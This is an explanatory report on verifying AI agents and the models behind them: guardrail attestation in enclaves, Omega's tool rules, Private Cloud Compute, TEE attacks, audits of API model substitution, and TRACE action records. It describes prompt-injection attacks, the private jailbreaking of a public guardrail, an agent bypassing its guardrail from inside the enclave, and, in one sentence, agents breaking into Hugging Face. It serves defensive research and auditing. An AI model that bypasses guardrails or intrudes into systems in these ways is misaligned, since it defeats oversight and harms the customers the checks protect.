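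The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory and so needs a larger machine. Over a month, that comes to about $140 for the enclave server and less than $8 for the ordinary one. The price may put off a hobbyist, but it would be a small expense for a shop that pays out refunds all day. A developer who already rents a larger server would pay a smaller premium.

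### Unsafe answers with valid proofs

A guardrail's recall on unsafe content is the share of unsafe items that it flags. On ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, so it let through 46 of every 100 unsafe items. Each of those 46 can still carry a document with a valid signature, the right m and the right d, because the guardrail did run on it. Of the items that Llama Guard 3 flagged, 41 percent were harmless. Loki caught 81 of every 100 false answers but also rejected 39 of every 100 true ones.

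A customer who holds a valid proof can work out how much the guardrail has helped. Let p be the share of items that are unsafe before screening, u the guardrail's recall on unsafe items, and v its recall on safe ones. Among the items that pass, the unsafe share is

p(1 − u) / (p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v).

For Llama Guard 3, u was 0.54 and v was 0.89, and 13 percent of what it classified as safe was unsafe. Solving for p gives an unsafe share of about 22 percent before screening, which the guardrail reduced to 13 percent. If only 1 percent of an agent's output were unsafe before screening, the formula gives about 0.5 percent afterward. Because the guardrail cuts the risk by nearly half, a customer has reason to prefer an agent that provably uses one. The customer learns the size of that reduction from the accuracy test, not from the signature.

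The accuracy test also used conversations that nobody had designed to fool this particular setup, but a malicious developer can design an agent to fool it. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can run a private copy, reword the agent's instructions until the misleading answers pass, and only then put the agent online. Against such an agent, u might be close to zero, and all the proofs would still be valid. The paper's example is a financial news agent that gives false advice after its developer has jailbroken the guardrail (found wording that gets round it). Keeping g secret would make this harder, but then customers could not tell which guardrail the value m belonged to.

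The refund agent's guardrail is ordinary code, so no prompt can jailbreak it. Wrapping it in f would give the payment provider a stronger assurance than wrapping Llama Guard would, but the refund of 99 pounds would still come with a valid proof.

### What the measurement leaves out

The private agent is not part of m, so the shop could replace the model or rewrite the system prompt between two messages and both responses would come with valid proofs. The Sahara AI team wanted this flexibility because it lets a developer improve an agent without repeating a full audit, which a scheme that attests test results for a particular model would require. But the payment provider can then have proof that the guardrail ran on a request and still not know whether the shop is running build B.

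The agent also shares the enclave with the guardrail, and OpenClaw can execute code. If the agent managed to run arbitrary commands there, it could bypass the guardrail, perhaps by sending unscreened text to the component that requests attestations. The team suggests accepting only prompts and other non-executable text from the developer. This would close the most obvious route, but it would also exclude developers who want to add their own code.

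The models ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 through outside services, using OpenRouter for Llama Guard 3. So m covers the code that sends a text to OpenRouter and acts on the classifier's verdict, but not the classifier's weights. If the service switched to a weaker classifier, nothing in σ would change. The wrapper can check certificates to confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the team leaves users to decide whether to trust that the service runs the model it advertises.

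The general design provides a fresh attestation document for every message, but in the Telegram demonstration the agent offers one only when it considers a question important or when the user asks. A customer who checks only the first ten answers has no evidence about the eleventh, which the developer could send from an ordinary server with no guardrail.

The demonstration also leaves x out of d, so the document ties the response to the guardrail but not to the question. Suppose someone asks whether to keep an emergency fund in a savings account, and the agent replies, "Yes, that is a sensible place for your money." The developer could show the same reply, with the same valid document, to someone who had asked about a newly launched crypto token. The full version prevents this by using d = Hash(x, r).

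The Sahara AI team writes that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They propose that users insist on proofs for guardrails and wrappers that count as best practice. Researchers and developers would decide which ones qualify through published studies, shared benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Casual users could rely on that judgement instead of reading code. This would stop developers from choosing a weak guardrail and advertising the proof. It would do less against a developer who privately practises getting past the guardrail, because that developer would know in advance which one to practise on.

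### Omega and Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer whose memory the hardware shields from the cloud company. A graphics processor with similar protection runs the model, so the agent does not need an outside model service. The attestation report covers the agent's code, the rules it must follow, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), the user's input and the result.

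Bodea and colleagues measured hashing times of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega therefore does most of the hashing once and keeps the results. For each request, it hashes only what is new, mainly the input and the output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The user includes a nonce with each request to ensure that the report is fresh.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the components that the request required. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works. Their experiments used an incomplete prototype that lacked both the planned hardware barrier between the agents and the software that supervises them, and the start-up procedure that measures each layer of software as it loads.

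Omega also enforces rules on what an agent may do with its tools, and it evaluates them outside the agent, where the agent cannot change them. A rule for the refund agent could allow a payment call if the currency is euros and the amount is at most 100, and require a person's permission otherwise. (In Omega's rule language, permission comes from the user. The shop would have to make sure that this means a member of staff and not the customer who wants the money.)

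Bodea and colleagues tested such rules against five kinds of attack, each using an instruction planted in the agent's context. In one, the user asks for a guitar and the planted text says that guitars always come in pairs. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without rules and never with them, although for one kind, in which the planted text raises the amount of a money transfer, stopping the attack depended on a person noticing the wrong amount and refusing. The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, so the results are good evidence that Omega enforces a rule once someone has thought of it, but they don't show how many harmful actions a rule's author would overlook.

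Blocking the attacks did not always get the user's task done. With the best of three models, the agent made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts in normal use, 71 percent with planted instructions and no rules, and 81 percent with planted instructions and rules. Under a specification that lists only what the agent must not do, the 19 percent of prompts that did not lead to the correct call in the last case would count as successes.

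Nguyen and Husain's system, Agent Trust Infrastructure, checks some of the same components in the simulation described earlier, which included model swaps and edited prompts. When they replaced a web-search tool with a poisoned version, the check raised the share of attacks stopped from 81 to 100 percent. The simulation signs its certificates and log entries, but not the result of this check. Nguyen and Husain argue that a signature would add nothing there, because the measurement does not come from a separate party that might lie.

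The check took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the hash of the system prompt. No computer can read gigabytes of model weights in that time, so the check must compare some record of which model is in use, not the weights. It runs only once, when a request enters the federation. If the first agent passes the request to another, nobody checks the second agent's build. The software package that Nguyen and Husain released is closer to remote attestation. Each organisation puts the approved configuration into its agent's identity token, and the agent's host sends a signed report with every request. They have not tested the package against attacks.

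### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a consumer product since 2024. The product, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests to Apple's AI features (Apple Intelligence) that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's main promise, set out in *Private Cloud Compute*, is that the servers use personal data only to answer the request, do not keep it afterwards, and never let anyone else see it, including Apple's staff.

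In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promises that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple publishes the software image of every production build and records it in an append-only log, so it cannot remove entries unnoticed. The device verifies the server before sending any data and withholds the data if the check fails, whereas a Proof-of-Guardrail customer gets an answer first and may then verify it. Apple's protection therefore does not depend on the customer's patience or technical skill.

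Outsiders still have to examine the software behind the hash. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, found the design far better than many others but noted that the promise not to keep data depends on how Apple uses the system. Apple can keep that promise if the servers only run models, but if they also trained models on users' data, traces would remain in the weights. Comparing hashes does not distinguish these cases, though a researcher studying the published software might. Apple offers rewards for finding flaws and gives researchers access to servers in a research mode.

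In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Nvidia graphics processors and Intel chips. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), the tasks that need the cloud include complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Apple now relies on machines that it neither designed nor houses. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and any component that someone could exploit to steal user data must rely on attestation roots from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview period, so the early previews ran with fewer of them.

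All these measures concern what happens to the user's data. If an agent on one of these servers booked the wrong flight, the attestation would still be valid.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Every design here that relies on hardware attestation assumes that nobody can get at the signing key. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server can break this assumption for some widely used TEEs. The attacks involve placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The first ones worked only on older memory, but the latest, TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, also works on current memory. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attacker must also control the server's operating system, and the attack defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

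SecurityWeek reported that the attackers could extract attestation keys. In Proof-of-Guardrail, someone who holds such a key can take the expected value of m from the developer's website, compute d = Hash(x, r) for any response they like, and sign both. The signature, m and d will all pass the user's checks, even though f never ran. This is worse than a leak of private data from one machine, because the user cannot tell the forged document from a real one. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. A user who compared those measurements with the expected ones would have rejected it, but a forger can just as easily insert the expected ones.

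Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this type outside the scope of the protection they promise. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigations. After one of the earlier attacks, as SecurityWeek reported, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness.

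AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for another flaw that requires physical access, although the company considers it out of scope too. Manufacturers treat flaws that an attacker can exploit through software as their responsibility. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that an administrator of the host machine could use to undermine the isolation, and AMD released or scheduled fixes. A verifier therefore also has to know whether the machine has received its updates.

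How much the physical attacks matter depends on who has the server. If the refund shop runs its agent on a machine in its own back office, the shop can open the case itself, so a signature from that machine gives the payment provider little protection against a determined shop. If the shop rents a server in a large data centre, it would need help from someone inside to attack the machine, so the payment provider is mainly trusting the data centre's locks and staff. Open networks that let anyone contribute a machine are the most exposed, because anyone could have the hardware. Apple's ledger and second root of trust try to address this by ensuring that neither a key extracted from a machine outside the fleet nor a key from only one vendor should be enough for an attack.

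The Proof-of-Guardrail prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, whereas the reported attacks concerned technology from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The Sahara AI team lists Amazon among the parties that a user has to trust to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. Amazon also owns the building that houses the hardware. A shop's customer therefore has to trust a very large company with no obvious interest in faking an 80-euro refund, instead of a small business they may never have heard of.

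## Checking which model answers behind an API

The attestations in the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype did not cover the models, because the wrapper reached them through other companies' services. Grigor and colleagues point out that many deployed agents depend on outside models in this way. The agent's software sends text to an API (application programming interface), an address where a program can make requests, and gets text back. The customer chooses a model by name and pays its price, but sees only the replies.

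Suppose build B of the refund agent specifies a model M whose weights are public, and the shop pays a hosting company to run M. The host could save money by running a smaller model under M's name, or by quantizing M, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. A bug in the host's serving software could also distort the replies, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. In each case, the running agent would differ from the build the shop tested.

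The shop has to infer from the replies which build it is using, whereas testers normally know the build and study its outputs to learn how it behaves. If the replies look like M's, the shop can infer that M probably produced them. This inference is stronger the more the likely substitutes' answers would have differed from M's.

### What the simpler tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried out the available tests against a host that wants to avoid detection. By their definition, a host is honest if, for every prompt x that the customer might send,

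P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x),

where y is a reply, P_actual is the probability that the API returns it, and P_spec is the probability that M would. They considered four ways for a dishonest host to hide the difference:

- It quantizes M, which changes the replies very little.
- It sends a random share of requests to a cheaper model and the rest to M.
- It recognises likely audit prompts, such as benchmark questions, and uses the real M only for those.
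- It withholds information that an auditor needs, such as the settings it uses.

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Models generally named their family or developer, but they correctly stated their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. Asking therefore cannot expose a host that replaces a large model with a smaller one from the same family. A host that substitutes a model from a different family can add a system prompt telling it to claim another identity, and this usually worked.

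Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. In earlier work by other researchers, such a classifier distinguished unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one family with about 80 percent. When Cai and colleagues used the method to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, its accuracy was 48.7 to 51.7 percent, where guessing gives 50.

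Benchmarks also could not reliably detect quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and its quantized version scored 77.84. By the usual formula for comparing proportions, an auditor who knew the true score exactly would need more than 100,000 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. On GPQA, another exam, the quantized version scored higher than the original. Because benchmark questions are public, the host can also recognise them and use the real M to answer them.

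Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its reply. Even small changes to the weights shift these probabilities, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence software alone can give. But the auditor needs M's weights to compute the correct values, and even honest hosts' values differ slightly. The host can also stop returning the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

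### Comparing two sets of replies

Cai and colleagues also tested a statistical method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy of M and to the API, and tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The distance between the two is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

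Here P is M's distribution and Q is the API's. For the same prompt, y and y′ are two independent replies from M, and z and z′ are two from the API. E is the average over many such draws. The function k counts the positions where two replies have the same token. The distance is close to zero if the API's replies resemble M's as closely as M's resemble one another.

For example, M might answer "yes" to a single yes-or-no prompt 90 percent of the time, and the API 70 percent. Two replies from M then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the API with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

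An audit collects a limited number of replies, so there will be some distance between the two sets by chance even if the API runs the claimed model. To estimate how much distance chance produces, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. The API fails if the original distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled distances.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, this kind of test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made) with a median power of 77.4 percent, where power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Replacing M with an entirely different model was easier to detect. The test detected every such swap except some between Llama models, which it detected about three quarters of the time.

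Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

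A failed test shows a difference but not its cause, which could be quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. A pass is also hard to interpret. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so either it did not quantize the endpoints that passed or the test did not detect it.

### Hiding a substitute among genuine replies

A host can escape a two-sample test by cheating only some of the time. If it sends a share s of requests to a substitute A and the rest to M, the API's distribution is Q = (1 − s)P + sA. The MMD is a squared distance between averages, so

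MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, A).

Diverting a fifth of the requests reduces the distance to a twenty-fifth of what full replacement would give. In the yes-or-no example, it drops from 0.08 to 0.0032, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Cai and colleagues found this effect when they mixed replies from large Llama models with replies from the models' quantized versions. At 20 percent substitution, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, which matches the false-positive rate they had set. For smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time even when every reply came from the quantized version, far below the median power that Gao and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the shuffling procedure, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power, but the gap also suggests that a single figure for power is a poor guide to how the test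 will perform on another model.

Newer tests can detect smaller shares of substituted replies. Honest hosts serve the same model with different settings, so their replies vary too. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual replies that would be unusual for M at any temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the replies, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

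*API-TAIL* scores the replies on the auditor's own hardware, which requires M's weights. *KBF* (2026) needs only access to the developer's official API, so it also works for closed models. The auditor sends questions at the limit of M's knowledge, chosen because M answers them consistently and, where useful, because a cheaper model answers them differently. In simulations, this method detected 95 percent of hosts that diverted 15 percent of their requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates how much of the traffic the host diverted, but only if the auditor has already added the substitute to its library. *API-TAIL* tested substitute models, which are generally easier to detect than a quantized M, so its results do not overturn Cai and colleagues' findings on quantization.

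### Audits of resellers and hosts

Developers of closed models sell access at official prices and only in certain countries, and a market of unofficial resellers has developed in response to these limits. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited three services closely, buying access to eight models from each.

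The main tool used by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its library whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one unusually poorly. When the researchers tried the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of cases without substitutions and missed 5 percent of substitutions. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 endpoints without substitutions would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

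Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. At two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. But in four cases the best match was larger or newer than the model the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to make that kind of substitution deliberately, so those cases may reflect careless routing or an error by LLMmap. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it or establish the seller's intent.

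Identifying the model may not be enough. LLMmap matched all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model, yet their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent for Google's own API. The resellers may have served the right model with different settings or broken software, or LLMmap may have missed a substitution. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause from outside.

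A reseller could remove some of this doubt by proving where each reply came from. Grigor and colleagues use notarised transcripts of the encrypted connection between an agent's host and a model provider to prove that a reply came from the provider's own address and that nobody altered it on the way. A call with this proof typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The method exposes a dishonest reseller, but the customer still has to trust that the provider ran the model it named.

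Third-party hosts can also degrade openly published models. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of the model with a reference version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity on rough measures of how the model called tools. This matters for agents because they act through tool calls. The refund agent could write good messages and still send malformed or unnecessary calls to the payment tool. Low similarity gives the shop a reason to avoid the host, but doesn't show whether the host changed the weights or mishandled the text of the tool calls.

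### Re-execution and rounding errors

With M's weights, an auditor can run the same prompt on a trusted machine and compare the outputs, which is known as re-execution. The outputs can differ even with greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always picking the token with the highest score. When Cai and colleagues compared several hosts' greedy replies with their own on 100 prompts, the two never matched exactly.

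The cause is rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 as 0.4. If it adds the same numbers in another order, 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4), it first rounds −999.6 to −1000 and gets 0. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other customers' requests they are handling. Some models also send each token through only a few of their internal components, and which ones they use can depend on the other requests.

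These errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates have almost equal scores. Every later token depends on that choice, so the replies then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a Qwen model gave 80 different outputs. The same work showed that special software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware. An auditor whose machines differ from the host's still has to allow for it.

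### Token-DiFR: replaying the random choices

DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". The main version, Token-DiFR, works even when the host samples its tokens at random, because computers generate that randomness from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce it. For each possible token i, the model computes a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

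t = the token i that maximises ℓ_i + T × g_i.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the host's entire reply through a trusted copy of M in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. It adds the same noise and finds the token v that it would have picked. If the host picked a different token h, the verifier records the gap between their totals:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_h + T × g_h).

If the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "approved" and 5.2 for "granted", and the host wrote "granted", the gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding. If the total for "granted" were 2.1, the gap of 3.2 would be much harder to explain. The verifier reads the host's own text up to each position, so one early disagreement does not invalidate later comparisons. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens and checks whether the result lies within the range of honest runs.

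More than 98 percent of honest hosts' tokens exactly matched the verifier's. With 300 tokens and false alarms limited to 1 percent, the test scored more than 0.999 at telling M from a version quantized to 4 bits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes took more text to detect. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's stored record of the conversation, for example, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

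Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which differences to accept. On their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, a popular Hugging Face software package deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit compression did. They left that package out of their main set of honest configurations. With two types of processor in the honest set, the basic score for this model could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, although it could when the verifier used the same hardware as the host. The shop would therefore have to decide how much variation build B permits before accusing a host of running something else.

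Token-DiFR requires M's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. It also requires the host to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. If the host doesn't cooperate, a customer can still test greedy replies, but a dishonest host could run M properly for greedy requests and use a setup that takes less compute for all the others.

### TOPLOC: checking the model's internal values

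In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records part of the model's internal state. As a model reads and writes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Because rounding affects small activations much more than large ones, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest values from the last layer every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte record. Storing all the values would take about 262 kilobytes. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of M, counts how many of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude, and checks the finer digits.

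The cut-off is 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different processors and with different software produced at most 28. When Ong and colleagues secretly added a system prompt, even one that only told the model to praise tacos, the runs produced at least 67. Other models produced at least 125. In their tests, the method had no false positives or false negatives, including when they ran M at a lower precision than promised. But they warn that the margin is small for 8-bit precision, and that slight fine-tuning or a small edit to the prompt would be harder to detect.

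The TOPLOC paper compares its method with SVIP, an earlier method that trains a small extra model to turn activations into fingerprints. The paper reports that SVIP accepts 3 percent of dishonest runs and rejects 4.4 percent of honest ones, and that SVIP needs a trusted third party to keep retraining the extra model.

TOPLOC cannot show that M generated a reply. A host could write the reply with a small model, or by hand, then feed it through M and record the activations. The record would pass the check because M did process that text, so the refund shop's host could insert "refund approved" without being caught. Karvonen and colleagues make this criticism of all methods that check only internal states, including their own second method, Activation-DiFR. Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens, but they recommend combining it with Token-DiFR, which also checks the choice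 of words.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC, in which developers trained a model with the help of computers that they did not control. Checking a batch of work can be up to 100 times faster than producing it. The checkers can also sample batches at random, paying for valid work and penalising invalid work. Let f be the share of batches checked, R the reward, F the penalty and C the saving from cheating. If every check catches a cheat, cheating loses money on average when

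f × (R + F) > C.

With a reward of $1, a penalty of $9 and a saving of 50 cents from cheating (invented figures), checking just over 5 percent of batches is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Re-execution requires the verifier to have M's weights and enough hardware to run it. A zero-knowledge proof would remove both requirements:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it fixes them without revealing them.
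2. For each reply, the host runs the model and constructs a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, gave this output.
3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights or running the model.

The customer must also know that the commitment belongs to M. If M is public, anyone with the weights can confirm this. If M is secret, its developer has to vouch for the commitment, and the proof then shows that the host used the weights the developer named.

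Constructing the proof is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) per token for Llama 2 7B with ZKTorch (2025). At that rate, a 100-token reply would take about three days. For zkLLM (2024), they cite 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof of one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of these systems also require developers to rewrite the model as a long series of basic arithmetic operations. According to Ong and colleagues, this reduces the model's quality and prevents hosts from using the fast software they normally use.

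Ong and colleagues estimate from the zkLLM figures that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to check, which is probably too pessimistic. They treat the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to make one, which fits the purpose of the method better. If the 986 seconds are the time to commit to the weights, the host needs to do that only once. A single proof covering the finished text might also take far less time than 2,000 separate ones. Even so, a single pass at 803 seconds is much too slow for a customer waiting for a chat reply.

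| Method | What it needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Trusted samples of M's replies | Less than $1 per audit |
| Token-DiFR | M's weights, the seed and the sampling method | One pass over each checked reply, and nothing extra for the host |
| TOPLOC | M's weights and records from the host | 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token for the host, 81 ms to check |
| Trusted execution environment | Suitable hardware and a host willing to attest | 3% lower throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, 15% with one |
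| Zero-knowledge proof (ZKTorch) | A commitment to M's weights | About 2,646 s per token |

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in a trusted execution environment on one graphics processor. It produced 99 tokens a second for a single user, so 100 tokens took about one second. A host that wants to prove today which model it runs would almost certainly choose this kind of hardware and accept depending on its manufacturer. If the host refuses to cooperate, the customer can only test the text and, if M's weights are public, replay replies generated with greedy decoding.

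### Unsampled requests and genuine misbehaviour

An audit that checks only a sample of replies can miss substitutions. If a host substitutes 1 percent of replies at random and the shop replays 300 of them, the chance of missing every substituted reply is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the shop draws the 300 at random from its real traffic. A host that recognises the shop's test prompts can answer those with the promised model and substitute only replies to customers. Token-DiFR helps because the shop can choose which replies to check after the host has sent them. But a short reply may contain too few tokens to reveal quantization, and a host that diverted only requests in pounds could escape an audit whose sample included none of them.

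A statistical test may also miss small differences between models that matter to the shop. Suppose M breaks the refund rule once in 1,000 requests and its quantized version breaks it five times. In 200 replies, the shop would expect 0.2 breaches from M and 1 from the quantized version, too few to tell the models apart. If their wording is also nearly identical, the host could serve the quantized version and pass the audit, even though the breach rate is five times what the shop measured in testing.

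Finally, M itself may be the problem. If M splits the refund for the 180-euro coat into two payments of 90 euros, a verifier using the same weights, prompt and seed should get the same two payment calls, so the host will pass the check.

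## Signed records of what an agent did: the TRACE specification

To discover that the refund agent paid back the 180-euro coat in two halves, someone needs a record of the agent's payments, because rerunning the model does not reveal this. Most business software keeps logs, but the operator can usually edit them, and an outsider cannot tell whether it has. Signed action records are an attempt to fix this. Several groups proposed formats for them in 2026, and the one backed by the largest companies is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence).

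OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (software that protects data inside TEEs), presented TRACE in June 2026. In August it contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as co-developers, while TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the others as founding collaborators. It is less clear who runs the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the group.

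The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.

A TRACE record does not contain enough to prove what an agent did, although OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said of agents that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The company pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and rightly argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force.

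### One record for one refund

TRACE mostly combines existing standards. The record uses the Entity Attestation Token format for signed statements about a device or program. The roles of attester, verifier and relying party come from RFC 9334. TRACE uses SPIFFE for the agent's name, SLSA for the software's build history, EAR for the verifier's verdict and SCITT for the public log.

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer 80 euros. It sends the payment call through cMCP, an open-source gateway and TRACE's reference implementation. The gateway accepts calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway runs inside a TEE, checks the call against written rules, and allows it, blocks it or blanks out part of it. It then logs the call and the decision, and signs a record with a key that never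 leaves the TEE.

By default, one record covers a whole session, so the shop would have to configure the gateway to produce one per call. The values below are invented, but the fields come from the example in *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What the payment provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | TRACE version 0.1 | Choose the right rules for reading the record |
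| iat | 6 October 2026, 10:15 UTC | Compare it with the time of the payment |
| subject | Name of the refund agent | Compare it with the name the shop supplied |
| model | Model M, its version and a hash of its weights | Compare the hash with build B's |
| runtime | AMD processor and a measurement | Compare the measurement with the approved one |
| policy | Hash of the rules, their version, and "enforce" | Hash the approved rules and compare |
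| data_class | "confidential" | Read the label |
| tool_transcript | Hash of the transcript, one call | Ask for the transcript and hash it |
| build_provenance | Who built the software, and its hash | Trace the software to its builder |
| appraisal | "affirming", and the verifier's address | Decide whether to trust that verifier |
| transparency | Address of a log entry | Look up the entry |
| cnf | Public key | Check the record's signature |

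According to the PyPI page, anyone can verify each field without contacting the issuer. This is true of the signature and of any hash whose expected value the payment provider already has, but not of a label such as "confidential", because the signature shows only that nobody changed the label.

A careful verifier would also compare the fields with each other. In the published example, the issue time decodes to 23 June 2025, but the address of the log entry contains the date 23 June 2026. This is almost certainly a mistake in the example, but a signature covering both dates would still be valid.

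With cMCP, the measurement in the runtime field identifies the gateway, not the agent. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the version from June, mentions only the hash of the rules as going into the attestation report. AgenTrust's later description adds the gateway's code and settings. This matters because a modified gateway could load the approved rules, ignore them and report the right hash. Neither description includes the agent in the measurement, so a match supports the claim that the guardrail ran, but not that the agent is build B.

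The model field does not fill that gap on its own when the model is closed. The published example names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, and gives a hash of its weights. An operator who uses Claude through an API never has those weights and cannot compute the hash, so the payment provider would have to rely on Anthropic for it.

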